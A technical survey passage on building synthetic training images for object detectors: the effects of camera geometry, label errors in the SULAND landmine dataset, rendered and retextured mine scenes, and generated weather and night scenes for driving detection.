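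Tilting the camera has a similar effect. At 60 degrees from the vertical, a camera 5 metres up is 10 metres from the object, so the object is 12 pixels wide. If the object lies flat, foreshortening halves its other dimension to 6 pixels.

Changing the lens can harm detection as much as moving the camera. A camera that produces images 1,920 pixels wide has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels with a 60-degree field of view, but only 960 with a 90-degree one. If the road camera's developers fit the wider lens to see more of the carriageway, every object shrinks in the image as if it were 1.7 times as far away.

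Gallagher and colleagues flew their drone at four heights. The average score over mine types fell from 65.1 per cent at 5 metres to 25.4 at 20 metres. Small mines became hard to detect at lower heights than large ones. At 10 metres, plastic anti-tank mines still scored 72.3, but both kinds of anti-personnel mine scored only 17.3, less than half of their score at 5 metres. The training sets weren't divided by height, so they presumably included all four heights. If so, the loss reflects missing detail more than an unfamiliar viewpoint. In a separate comparison of four kinds of detector, the losses between 5 and 20 metres were only 19 to 24 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

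Changing the drone's height also changes its viewing conditions, whereas shrinking a picture changes only its resolution. Ciolino and Maddox (2024), in *From Pixels to Planes*, shrank satellite and aerial pictures of aircraft to simulate pixels from 0.3 to 2.4 metres wide. They conclude that accurate detection of most aircraft needs pixels no wider than 0.86 metres, particularly for wingspans under 20 metres. At that pixel width, a 20-metre wingspan covers about 23 pixels, almost the same as the mine from 5 metres up. This pixel count may not carry over to mines, because an aircraft on tarmac usually stands out more than a mine in grass.

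Synthetic objects should therefore appear at the sizes they will have in the images the detector will be used on. In *Evaluating Object Detection Neural Networks for Landmine Detection*, York, Pereira and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of cut-and-paste images and got the most robust models when the pixel size in training matched that of the final data. The abstract gives no scores for this comparison, but it reports an mAP of 0.936 for a detector trained on 10,000 synthetic images and 0.983 for one trained on 1,000 real images.

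### Why a random position and size fall short

A simple paste program picks a position, a rotation and a size independently of each other. In a real photograph they depend on one another. If a level camera at height H looks along a flat road, a point at distance D appears

y = f·H / D

pixels below the horizon, and an object of width W at that point covers W·y / H pixels. The position in the frame therefore fixes the size.

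Suppose the road camera is 6 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A 3-metre ladder lying across the lane 60 metres away appears 100 pixels below the horizon in the image and is 50 pixels wide. A program that picks any width between 25 and 100 pixels at that height in the frame produces ladders between 1.5 and 6 metres long.

Rotation causes a larger error. If the same ladder lies along the road, from 60 to 63 metres away, it covers only about 5 pixels from top to bottom. Turning the cut-out by 90 degrees makes it 50 pixels tall, which would be right for a 3-metre ladder standing upright or a 60-metre ladder lying along the road.

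Resizing the object doesn't imitate a different camera height either. If a developer shrinks a 12-cm mine from 24 pixels to 8 and pastes it into a picture taken from 5 metres, each pixel of the surrounding grass still covers 0.5 cm, so the picture shows a 4-cm mine seen from 5 metres.

Shrinking the whole picture works better. For a camera that points straight down at nearly flat ground, a threefold reduction gives the mine and the grass the sizes they would have from 15 metres. Averaging each block of nine pixels cuts independent noise to a third, so the developer has to add some back. Enlarging a picture can't imitate a lower flight in the same way, because it adds no detail. Tilting the view is harder still, because a tilted camera would record the sides of stones and tufts, which the original picture doesn't show.

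### When plausible placement helps

Earlier comparisons of random and plausible positions gave mixed results for detectors that predict ordinary bounding boxes. The case for correct geometry is stronger in 3D detection, where the detector must predict an object's location, size and orientation in space. If an inserted object is the wrong size for its distance, the network learns from a wrong answer.

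*3D Copy-Paste* (2023) inserted 3D models into indoor images and compared random placement with physically possible positions, poses and sizes. It found that the insertions helped only when their geometry was plausible. When the lighting also matched, mAP was 2.8 points higher than without insertion. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, floating objects did better than an adaptation of this method, but that test scored ordinary bounding boxes.

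Placement can affect a detector in ways that some scores don't measure. In *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025) added vehicles to reconstructed driving scenes. In one version each vehicle faced the same way as the nearest real one, and in the other it faced a random direction. The mAP was the same for both, but random directions significantly reduced the detector's orientation error. A road operator who needs only a box around a fallen ladder might not notice the difference.

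Random positions can also help if the program updates the object's appearance for each one. *DR.CPO* (2023) works with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and records a scene as points. A car recorded nearby has many points, so if the program moves it farther away without changing it, its points are too dense for that distance. Once the program recomputed the density and the hidden parts for each new position, placing cars at random was essential to the improvement. The equivalent for a photograph would be to recompute a mine's size, shading and visible sides whenever the program moves it.

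### Moving a detector to another camera

A detector may also have to work with a camera mounted differently. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered the same driving scenes, with identical streets, traffic and light, using different arrangements of cameras on the vehicle. Changing only the camera arrangement shifted performance substantially, by an amount that depended strongly on the detector's design.

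The same work calculates a distance between two camera arrangements from their calibration data. This distance correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy, so it can help rank new installations by difficulty before anyone labels images. The developers of the road camera could use a similar measure to decide which gantries need new training images first, although the published tests concern cameras on vehicles.

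Some detectors can correct for a new camera mounting. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) moved published driving detectors to other vehicles. One detector was trained on images from side cameras tilted about 18 degrees downwards, while the new side cameras were almost level. The corrections include re-rendering each image with the field of view used in training and giving the network the difference in camera height. The second works only if the network takes camera geometry as an input, which an ordinary box detector does not.

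### Mines in Italy and the United States

SULAND tests changes in emplacement and camera placement together with many others. Vivoli, Bertini and Capineri (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Surface Landmines Using Optical Imaging*, recorded it with a phone camera on a remote-controlled robot. The targets are the PFM-1 and the PMA-2, a round mine also known as the starfish. They filmed on steep, moderate and gentle slopes, because the slope changes the camera's angle to the ground, and included bushes, branches, walls and rocks.

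The released dataset has 29,335 images from Italy, for training and in-distribution testing, and 4,436 from the United States, for out-of-distribution testing. The American fields have short, medium and long grass, which sometimes covers the mines. In the American images, the PFM-1 is a different shade of green, and the PMA-2 appears in blue as well as green.

Vivoli and colleagues reported that their detectors missed at most 1.6 per cent of the mines in the Italian test. They gave no scores for the American images but wrote that both versions of the detector struggled with them.

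Lekhak and colleagues went through the dataset frame by frame and published a revision, SULAND_v2, in July 2026. They kept the images and redrew the labels by hand, and three reviewers voted on each change. The number of boxes rose from 10,843 to 12,433. In the Italian training images, they added 3,134 boxes and removed 1,930. Some old boxes marked empty ground, often because an annotation continued after the mine had left the frame, and others were much larger than the mines they marked.

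Treating the old Italian labels as a detector's output and scoring them against the new ones gives a precision of 62.1 per cent and a recall of 51.1 per cent. This casts doubt on the original figure of 1.6 per cent, since an unlabelled mine couldn't count as missed. Some of the original false alarms may also have been real mines.

### Reversed class numbers

The American labels had a more damaging fault. In the Italian files, class 0 means PFM-1 and class 1 means PMA-2, but in the American files the numbers are swapped. If a detector trained on the Italian files correctly finds a PFM-1 in an American image, it outputs 0, which the evaluation program scores as PMA-2. One correct detection counts as both a false positive and a missed mine.

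Lekhak and colleagues measured the effect by training five sizes of YOLOv8 on each version of the Italian labels and scoring the same predictions against different versions of the American labels. The table gives the average mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Training labels | American labels as released | Class numbers corrected | Fully revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 35.0 | 38.4 |
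| Revised | 10.5 | 38.2 | 42.9 |

Correcting the test numbering added about 25 points for the detectors trained on the original labels, without changing the detectors or their boxes. Once the numbering was right, revised training labels added another 3 to 5 points. Even then, the average of 42.9 was less than half the 87.5 the same detectors reached on the Italian test images.

### Thirty-five detectors on the revised data

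Lekhak and colleagues then trained 35 detector configurations on the revised Italian images. The table shows the mAP of six of them at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, United States | Recall, United States | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.397 | 401 |
| YOLO11-Large | 0.906 | 0.529 | 0.430 | 294 |
| RT-DETR-Large | 0.809 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 151 |
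| D-FINE-Large | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.537 | 171 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.575 | 52 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.675 | 22 |

YOLOv12-Small had the best in-distribution score of all 35 models, and RF-DETR-Large had the best out-of-distribution score. A team that chose its detector using the Italian images would have picked YOLOv12-Small, which missed 60 per cent of the American mines. Larger models weren't reliably better. On the American images, YOLO11-Small scored 0.494, the medium version 0.391 and the extra-large version 0.438.

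RF-DETR-Large's strong result shows that most of the American mines are recognisable in the pictures, so long grass and too few pixels can't explain all of the other detectors' losses. RF-DETR-Large uses the pretrained network DINOv2, which also helped on the driving benchmark. Pretraining may explain part of its lead, but the detectors differ in many other ways.

Input size is one of them. Lekhak and colleagues shrank pictures to fit 640 by 640 pixels for the YOLO detectors, but allowed Faster R-CNN up to 800 pixels on the shorter side and 1,333 on the longer. In a widescreen frame, a mine is therefore about twice as many pixels wide for Faster R-CNN as for YOLO. The extra pixels may have helped Faster R-CNN, although RF-DETR did even better with pictures only 560 pixels across.

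The ranking is based on one training run per configuration and one pair of countries. The countries differ in too many ways to tell how much of the loss came from placement. Even the best detector missed about a third of the mines at a confidence cut-off chosen on Italian images.

### Building training images from photographs of a site

Malizia and colleagues used the American images to test a different approach, published in August 2026. They generated a training set for the new site from a few photographs of it and 3D models of the mines that a clearance team expects to find there, instead of reusing labelled pictures collected at another site. Before starting work, a team often knows from surveys and clearance records which mines to expect.

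The pipeline works as follows:

1. The team takes ten unlabelled photographs of the site.
2. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, receives one photograph and writes a script for the 3D program Blender. The script builds a rough scene of ground, plants, stones and sticks from simple shapes and estimates the camera's position.
3. Another program places one to three mines in each picture, with random position, partial burial and yaw, which is rotation about the vertical axis. It also varies the camera around the estimated position.
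4. Blender renders the pictures. The 3D scene supplies the bounding boxes, the masks and the visible fraction of every mine.
5. A diffusion model retextures each picture. The team first adapts it to the site with small crops from the ten photographs. It then adds some noise to the render and removes it again, which replaces the flat surfaces with more realistic grass and soil while largely keeping the layout.
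6. The program puts the rendered mines back, behind any grass that should cover them. A setting called α controls how much of the diffusion model's version remains on each mine.
7. A final step adds camera noise and compression to match the photographs.

The protection matters because the diffusion model was probably trained on very few images of mines and, when unrestricted, made them disappear into the vegetation. At α = 0 the mine stays exactly as Blender rendered it, and at α = 1 the image keeps what the diffusion model generated. Values in between give the mine a little of the surrounding texture but keep its shape and label.

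Malizia and colleagues made 1,000 pictures, 900 of them with mines, and divided the 1,580 mines equally between the two types. The median visible fraction of a mine was 0.96, and only 11 per cent of mines had less than 0.70 showing. The program set the strength of the sun from the average brightness of the photographs. The team left the sun's position and the time of day to future work, so the pipeline doesn't yet vary the direction of shadows on purpose.

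### Results at the new site

The team trained YOLO11-Large on each set of images and tested it on the American pictures. Their main score is macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the two types of mine. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Each score in the table is an average over five training runs.

| Training images | Macro-F1 | Recall, PFM-1 | Recall, PMA-2 | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
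|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,756 labelled photographs from Italy | 0.393 | 0.377 | 0.217 | 0.327 |
| Raw renders | 0.194 | 0.208 | 0.185 | 0.136 |
| Retextured, α = 0 | 0.441 | 0.579 | 0.196 | 0.346 |
| Retextured, α = 0.05 | 0.503 | 0.571 | 0.285 | 0.401 |
| Retextured, α = 0.10 | 0.584 | 0.577 | 0.418 | 0.481 |
| Retextured, α = 1 | 0.466 | 0.378 | 0.339 | 0.376 |

The best synthetic set scored 0.584, against 0.393 for the Italian photographs. The two sets are closer in size than they look, because only 5,234 of the photographs had a labelled mine. The Italian photographs also show nothing of the American test site, whereas the synthetic set used unlabelled pictures of it. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of synthetic mines from the benefit of training on pictures of the test site.

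The ten photographs came from the test images. Removing the matching frames from the test set left the best macro-F1 unchanged, but other frames from the same videos remained. This overlap is acceptable for a method meant to adapt to one field, but the results don't show how well the method would work in a second field that nobody has photographed.

All the synthetic sets contain the same mines in the same positions, buried and hidden by plants to the same extent. Their scores still range from 0.194 to 0.584, so plausible placement isn't enough if the surfaces look wrong. Most of the gain from α = 0 to α = 0.10 came from the PMA-2, whose recall doubled. Malizia and colleagues suggest that the PFM-1's unusual outline is enough to identify it, whereas identifying the plainer PMA-2 depends on its surface.

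The team never removed the random yaw, burial and camera positions one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The pipeline only approximates the camera's distance from the ground, so the mines may cover too many or too few pixels. The 3D models also have no dirt, weathering or worn paint.

Using one photograph instead of ten changed macro-F1 only slightly, to 0.562, probably because the grassland looked much the same throughout. A site with both asphalt and vegetation would need photographs of each. Reducing the training set from 1,000 generated pictures to 100 lowered macro-F1 to 0.514. Leaving out the added camera noise had no clear effect.

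Testing on synthetic pictures would not have helped to choose among these versions. Nearly every detector scored an mAP of at least 0.99 on synthetic pictures that it hadn't trained on, but macro-F1 on the real photographs ranged from 0.05 to 0.62 across all settings and runs. The synthetic test pictures came from the same 3D scene as the training pictures, so they contained the same plants, ground and mine models.

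### Did the reversed numbers distort the comparison?

Malizia and colleagues trained their baseline on Italian labels that exactly match the original SULAND release, with 5,510 boxes in 5,234 pictures. They don't mention the reversed class numbers. If they scored the Italian-trained detector against the American labels as released, its low score and the advantage of the synthetic images could both be artefacts of the reversal.

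The scores make this unlikely. In Lekhak and colleagues' tests, YOLOv8 detectors trained on the original Italian labels scored between 0.04 and 0.13 with the numbers reversed and between 0.31 and 0.41 with the numbers corrected. Malizia and colleagues' baseline scored 0.327, which is within the second range. They used YOLO11 and different training settings, so the match isn't proof, but they most likely corrected the numbering or used files that someone else had corrected.

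The baseline still learned from labels with missing mines and loose boxes. Lekhak and colleagues trained YOLO11-Large on the revised Italian labels with different training settings, and it scored 0.529 on the American images, compared with 0.481 for the best synthetic set. Some of that difference comes from their revised test labels, which raised the average for comparable YOLOv8 detectors by almost 5 points over the old labels with corrected numbers. Subtracting those points leaves about 0.48, the same as the best synthetic set.

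The synthetic images therefore beat one baseline and may only equal a better-trained one. Matching the results of thousands of labelled photographs by using ten unlabelled ones would still be valuable to a clearance team, but it would be a weaker result than beating them by 0.584 to 0.393. The choice of detector may matter more than either set of images, because RF-DETR-Large reached 0.799 with the Italian photographs alone. Training it on the synthetic images, and testing both versions against the revised American labels, would show whether the pipeline improves a detector that already performs well at a new site.

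## Building training data that varies the whole scene

Malizia and colleagues left it to future work to vary the sun's position in their mine scenes. A training set for every hour and season has to vary the sun's position and everything that changes with it. The developer has to choose which combinations of conditions to include and then find a way to make a labelled picture of each.

### How the factors depend on each other

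Date, hour and latitude determine the sun's position. The date also largely determines whether trees have leaves and how tall the grass is, and so how much of a mine it hides. Temperature determines whether rain or snow falls. Rain comes with cloud, which dims the light and softens shadows. It also wets the ground, which darkens soil and makes asphalt reflective. In dimmer light the camera exposes for longer or raises its gain, so a shower also adds blur or noise. After dark, drivers switch on their headlights, and a wet road reflects them.

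As probabilities, the main links are roughly

p(date, hour, weather, plants) = p(date, hour) × p(weather | date, hour) × p(plants | date),

where the bar means "given". The sun needs no term of its own because a program can calculate its position. Many programs instead draw each factor from its own list, which ignores the links.

Some of these links are physical. At 50 degrees north, the midwinter sun never climbs higher than 17 degrees. A program that samples the sun's height and the season separately can put the sun at 60 degrees over a December field there, with impossibly short shadows. Other links only concern frequency. Fog is often more common around sunrise than in the afternoon, but it can occur at either time. A program that ignores this link produces scenes that are possible, but in the wrong proportions.

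### Sampling from a site's records

Suppose the trees beside the road camera have leaves for half the year, and snow covers the ground on 10 per cent of days, always while the trees are bare. Fog occurs in 5 per cent of hours, and 60 per cent of those foggy hours are among the 10 per cent of hours closest to sunrise. The developers want 10,000 images.

| Combination | Following the site's records | Drawing each factor separately |
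|---|---|---|
| Snow, trees with leaves | 0 | 500 |
| Snow, bare trees | 1,000 | 500 |
| Fog around sunrise | 300 | 50 |
| Fog at other times | 200 | 450 |

When the program chooses each factor independently, half of the snow pictures show green trees, and fog under a low sun is only a sixth as common as it should be.

The developers can avoid both errors without working out any probabilities. Three years of hourly weather records contain 26,280 rows, each with a date, an hour, a temperature, the cloud cover, the rainfall and the visibility. The program draws a whole row, calculates the sun's position, and picks plants to suit the date. It can check the preceding rows for a shower that would have left the road wet. If the developers want more fog than the site usually gets, they can draw foggy rows more often, and each row will still have its original hour and season.

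Weather records have gaps, however. The station may be in a different valley, and a suspected minefield may have no station nearby. Three years of records may also not include the occasional late snowfall on green trees.

Text prompts can break the same links. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA system that generates driving videos from a street layout and a caption. A language model rewrites the caption of a real recording for a different time of day or different weather. Its instructions rule out some contradictions, such as sun glare in fog. But in one of the paper's examples, the original caption describes a suburban street lined with palm trees, and the snowy version describes the palms dusted with snow.

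Each rewrite also changes either the time of day or the weather, so a clear daytime recording can become a night scene or a rainy one, but apparently not a rainy night. Detectors trained on clear days lost the most accuracy on rainy nights.

### Four ways to make the pictures

Developers can photograph the site over a long period and insert objects into the pictures. Each background then shows conditions that really occurred together, so the relationships between factors such as time of day and weather are correct. The main drawback is the wait, and the rarest conditions may not occur before the data is needed.

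In **full 3D simulation**, developers build the scene from 3D models and set the sun, weather, plants and camera themselves. The renderer then computes shadows, haze and occlusion for the object and its surroundings together, and the labels are exact. Building the models takes a lot of work. *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins* (Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues, 2023) reports that scanning even a small, simple object and cleaning up the scan can easily take more than a day. Ren and colleagues add that simulated images often don't look photorealistic and that rare conditions need a lot of extra engineering.

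Developers can also reconstruct a 3D scene from recordings of a real place. The result looks more realistic, but it looks worse when the virtual camera moves far from the recorded viewpoints. The recorded light and weather are also hard to change.

In whole-image editing, a generative model changes a labelled daytime picture to night, rain or snow, and the developers reuse the labels. This needs no 3D models, though generating large numbers of images takes a lot of computing power. The labels stay valid only if the edit doesn't remove or move the labelled objects.

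In rendering and retexturing, a 3D scene provides the layout and labels, and a generative model adds realistic surfaces. The mine scenes use this method. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* does something similar with a much barer scene containing only road lines, poles, signs and boxes for vehicles.

| Route | Main cost | Labels | Evidence from real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real backgrounds | waiting for rare conditions | valid for inserted objects; others need labelling | better recognition of species at new wildlife cameras |
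| Full 3D simulation | modelling | exact | mixed gains in drone detection, with no test in real storms |
| Whole-image editing | computing and checking | valid if the objects survive | gains at night and in rain, but some editors do harm |
| Rendering and retexturing | modelling and computing | exact until the retexturing | large gain over plain renders for mines |

### Holding a generative model to the layout

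A prompt such as "a rainy street at night" produces some rainy street, but the labels belong to a particular one. To preserve the layout, developers often use a ControlNet, an additional network that reads a map aligned with the picture and steers the diffusion model as it removes noise. The choice of map determines what the model has to keep:

- A depth map keeps the broad arrangement of the scene and leaves colours and textures open.
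- An edge map or line drawing keeps outlines. A detailed one even includes the texture of tree bark, which makes the weather harder to change.
- A segmentation map marks which pixels belong to the road, the sky or a vehicle, without showing what the vehicle looks like.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAWG*, combine several of these maps for driving videos:

C = {depth, line drawing × M_object, sketch × (1 − M_sky)}.

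M_object is 1 on vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs, and 0 elsewhere. M_sky is 1 on the sky. The detailed line drawing therefore applies only to these objects. The coarser sketch applies everywhere except the sky, so the model can fill the sky with cloud. Depth applies to the whole image. Errors on the important objects also count for more in training.

For the road camera, the ladder would have to be in M_object, because depth would hardly preserve it. An 8-centimetre-thick ladder lying on the road changes the measured distance by little more than 1 per cent when the camera is 6 metres up and 60 metres away.

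*AutoAWG* uses different maps in different regions because no single map suits the whole picture. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) demonstrates this with Cosmos-Transfer 2.5, a later NVIDIA model that outside researchers ran without further training. They tried to turn foggy, snowy and rainy pictures into clear ones. When a blurred copy of the picture guided the model, the fog stayed because the copy contained it. When an edge map guided it, the model produced a clean, sunlit street but replaced the real façades and sky with fabricated ones. Hazy pictures from a river camera had almost no edges to follow, so the model produced a sunny riverbank and added the monitoring camera mentioned in the prompt to the foreground.

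*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when weather is added to a clear picture, the clear-weather geometry may be wrong for the new conditions. Snow piles up into new shapes, and puddles contain reflections that the original depth map doesn't include. The map also leaves out vehicle colours and road texture. Adding weather should otherwise be easier than removing it, since the clear picture has more edges.

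Their own model takes the original video as input instead of a map. To train it, they needed videos of the same drive in clear and bad weather, which hardly exist, so they generated clear versions of real bad-weather recordings. The model learned to turn each generated clear version into the real bad-weather recording.

Stein and colleagues used the same method on a smaller scale. Their image editor had drawn surface camouflage on vehicles poorly, so they took 14 photographs of camouflaged vehicles and used the editor to remove the camouflage. They then trained the editor further on these pairs. A detector trained with the resulting images scored 4.4 points higher in mAP on camouflaged vehicles than one trained without edited images.

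### Erased and invented objects

A generative model can follow a map closely and still lose an object. To check for this, researchers run an existing detector on the generated images and score it against the original labels. With the detector Hu and colleagues used, mAP was 35.5 on real nuScenes frames, 33.8 on *AutoAWG*'s versions and 18.2 on those of MagicDrive-V2, another driving-scene generator. These scores are for 3D detection, so they aren't comparable with the 2D box scores in earlier experiments. A small drop is encouraging, but a generator that barely changed the weather would also score well.

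Averages can hide the loss of rare objects. *FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that draws street scenes from a map, 3D boxes, depth and a text prompt. The generator recreated nuScenes scenes under their original conditions, so the losses can't be due to harder weather. The table shows a detector's AP for six of the ten classes.

| Class | Share of labelled training objects (%) | AP on real images | AP on generated images | Without extra weight for rare classes |
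|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 43.7 | 56.9 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Pedestrian | 19.7 | 44.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 |
| Bus | 1.4 | 38.5 | 17.5 | 1.2 |
| Construction vehicle | 1.3 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Motorcycle | 1.1 | 38.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Bicycle | 1.0 | 36.1 | 9.2 | 1.9 |

Cars kept about two thirds of their score, bicycles a quarter, and construction vehicles almost nothing. The last column shows an earlier version of the generator, trained without extra weight for rare classes. In the final version, an error on a pixel counts 1 + 0.02·w times as much as usual, where w is the total number of labelled objects divided by the number in the pixel's class. The factor is about 1.05 for a car and 2.4 for a bus. This helped considerably, but fallen ladders and landmines are rarer than any class in the table.

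If an editor erases the ladder from 5 per cent of 1,000 pictures, 50 boxes will mark empty road, and the detector will learn to report ladders where there are none. Cars that the editor adds without labels also do harm.

Ning and colleagues try to prevent such changes with a reward during training:

R = Σ w_k · IoU(mask of k before, mask of k after).

Here k stands for lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles, and w_k sets the importance of each. A vehicle that moves or vanishes lowers the reward. They calculate the reward without asking the model to change the weather, because heavy rain can hide a pedestrian who is still there. A developer who checks edited pictures with a detector has the same problem, because a missing detection at night doesn't prove that the object is gone.

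Ren and colleagues use a vision-language model to check their finished videos for faults such as distorted shapes and disappearing objects, and they discarded 3 per cent of the clips as a result. But they instruct the model to judge only the video, without the layout, so it would not see an object disappear if that object was missing from every frame.

The safest approach for a rare object is to put the original back after the edit, as the mine pipeline does, but the developer then has to match the object's light and haze to the new scene. If the developer inserts the object before the edit, the model can adjust its lighting but may also redraw or remove it.

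### Generated weather in driving experiments

Ren and colleagues trained their generator on about 20,000 hours of driving and then made seven synthetic variants of each real clip, including night, rain, snow and fog. They tested whether the variants helped a detector find vehicles in 3D. The scores below are LET-AP, a form of average precision that tolerates some error in distance, multiplied by 100. "Equal" means each round of training used as many synthetic clips as real ones.

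| Real clips | Synthetic clips | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none | 29.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| 2,000 | equal | 33.7 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
| 20,000 | none | 45.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| 20,000 | equal | 48.9 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 47.8 |

Adding synthetic clips improved every score, even with 20,000 real clips. Increasing the number of real clips from 2,000 to 20,000 helped much more, raising the overall score by 16 points, compared with 3.8 for adding synthetic clips to the smaller set. The gains from synthetic clips were not concentrated in bad weather. With 2,000 real clips, the fog score rose by 4.3 points and the overall score by 3.8. With 20,000, the fog score rose by 2.4 points and the overall score by 3.0, so the gap between the two scores grew slightly.

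More synthetic data didn't always help. With six cameras and 2,000 real clips, adding one synthetic clip for every two real ones raised the fog score from 32.0 to 32.8, but adding one for every real clip lowered it to 31.7.

A second experiment, on finding lane lines in 3D, compared the generated videos with Albumentations, a software library that imitates rain, fog and darkness with simple changes to pixels. Training on 2,000 real clips gave an F1 score in rain of 0.458 without augmentation, 0.483 with the simple changes and 0.506 with generated videos. In fog, the best scores were 0.524, 0.551 and 0.573 respectively. The simple changes gave about half the improvement of the generated videos with a tiny fraction of the computation.

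NVIDIA ran all these tests itself, mostly on its own footage. The real clips included some bad weather, so the tests mainly show the effect of making a rare condition more common in training.

Jeong and colleagues trained a driving model on nuScenes scenes with no night or rain, then added generated versions of those scenes. The table gives the model's 3D detection mAP on real night and rain scenes.

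| Source of night or rain images | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 31.6 |
| Hand-made filters | 7.4 | 30.8 |
| DriveArena | 8.9 | 33.5 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 33.9 |
| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 35.2 |

FrozenDrive nearly tripled the night score, although detectors find far fewer objects in its pictures than in real ones, so imperfect pictures can evidently still be useful for training. The filters barely helped at night and slightly lowered the score in rain.

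The driving model was trained without real night images, but the generators very probably had some, since Jeong and colleagues describe night and rain as conditions seen in the generators' training. The experiment therefore shows that a generator can pass on what it has learned about darkness. No driving model in the comparison was trained on real night images, so the experiment can't show how close the generated images come to replacing them.

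Snow is a stricter test because nuScenes has none. FrozenDrive leaves its underlying image generator, Stable Diffusion, unchanged and trains only the network that steers it. Jeong and colleagues argue that further training on scenes without snow makes a generator forget what snow looks like. They measured how well each picture matched a description of snow:

- real snow scored 0.271;
- FrozenDrive scored 0.251;
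- DriveArena scored 0.228;
- MagicDrive-V2 scored 0.218;
- pictures in normal weather scored 0.195.

The measure shows only that the pictures look snowy, and the team didn't test detection in real snow. The result is still a useful warning for the road camera's developers, who might adapt an editor to summer footage and then use it to generate winter scenes.

Hu and colleagues also added their generated images to nuScenes, in sunny, rainy and night versions, which raised a detector's mAP from 35.5 to 37.5. They report only the average over all conditions, so it is unclear whether any of the gain came from scenes with bad weather.

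### Night images and a few real ones

*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* includes the comparison with real night images that the driving experiments lack. Its generator turns labelled daytime images into night ones, and during training a detector checks that pedestrians keep their shape and position. The table gives the log-average miss rate (the share of missed pedestrians, averaged over several false-alarm rates), so lower is better.

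| Training images | Pedestron (%) | YOLO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 20 | 19 |
| With synthetic night images | 16 | 18 |
| With synthetic and a few real night images | 14 | 17 |
| With all the real night images | 14 | 16 |

Synthetic images alone closed two thirds of the gap for Pedestron, a pedestrian detector, but only a third for YOLO. Pedestron matched full training on real images once the added real images equalled 20 per cent of the synthetic set, and YOLO came close at 5 per cent. Some of this improvement may come from the real images alone.

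Training on generated night images can make a detector worse. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) trained one detector on 36,728 real daytime images from BDD-100K and others on the same kind of images after various programs had converted them to night. Detectors trained on some of the converted sets scored lower on real night images than the daytime-only detector. The paper attributes this to invented details such as spurious lights, which act as errors in the labels. A developer therefore needs a daytime-only detector for comparison before trusting any converted images.

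Hofmeijer and colleagues, who review the use of synthetic data to make detectors work in new conditions, also find that adding a small number of real images often brings a large improvement. They suggest that a detector trained only on synthetic images may rely on artefacts that real images lack, and that even a few real images can correct this. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features such as edges into objects. A few real images could adjust these combinations, whereas relearning the simple features would take far more data. They still list why a few real images help so much as an open question.

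The way real images are combined with synthetic ones during training also matters. If 50 real pictures are mixed with 10,000 synthetic ones and the detector trains on random batches of 16, only about one batch in 12 contains a real picture. That may be why mixing failed in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, while training on the two sets in turn worked. Drawing real pictures more often also helps, but the detector may then memorise them.

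A small team can also use unlabelled real pictures to teach an image editor what the site looks like, as the mine pipeline did with ten photographs. For the mine-search drone, the most valuable labelled pictures would probably show replica mines at dusk or in tall grass, where synthetic images are least reliable.

### Wide variation or a close match?

Developers who build a scene from scratch can vary it as widely as possible or try to copy one site. Domain randomization, the first approach, draws light, textures, backgrounds and poses from very wide ranges, often without regard to plausibility, in the hope that the real site will look like another variation. Its supporters wouldn't necessarily object to green trees in the snow, because such images stop a detector from using bare trees as a clue.

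Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which more variation improved results on real images more than greater realism did. In one, a more varied set of simulated military vehicles led to better detection. In Lenhard and colleagues' drone experiment, variety also accounted for most of the gain at one of the sites.

Evidence also supports closely matching training images to test images. Retexturing the mine scenes to look like the test site tripled the score achieved with plain renders, and realistic foliage clearly outperformed black bars in Stein and colleagues' tests. York and colleagues' mine detectors did best when the pixel sizes matched.

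But copying a site exactly is slow. Sudhakar and colleagues did it for 20 household objects on a table, matching the camera angles, lamps and background of real photographs, and they call the time and skill required "prohibitive" for most research teams. They also added one fault at a time to the 3D copies, such as holes, blurred textures or the wrong lighting, and compared the resulting loss of mAP with the hours an artist would need to repair the fault. This comparison helps a team decide which details are worth the effort.

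Much of the disagreement comes from how the detectors will be used. The road camera will film the same carriageway for years, so its developers know the viewpoint and can look up the weather. For this camera, every training image that shows an irrelevant street, or the sun where it never appears at that site, takes the place of a useful one. The mine-search drone will fly over fields that nobody has photographed, so training images that match last year's field too closely could make its detector worse at the next one.

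A developer can also combine the approaches by drawing most pictures from site records and the rest from wide ranges:

p_train = (1 − ε) · p_site + ε · p_wide.

With ε = 0.2, the 10,000 road images would include 250 of fog around sunrise, close to the 300 in the records. They would also include 100 of snow on green trees, to cover a late snowfall. The wide part should still follow the physical links, so that no picture has a high sun in midwinter. To test whether the mixture is worth using, the developers could train three detectors on the same number of images, with ε set to 0, 0.2 and 1, and compare them on real pictures from the site and elsewhere.

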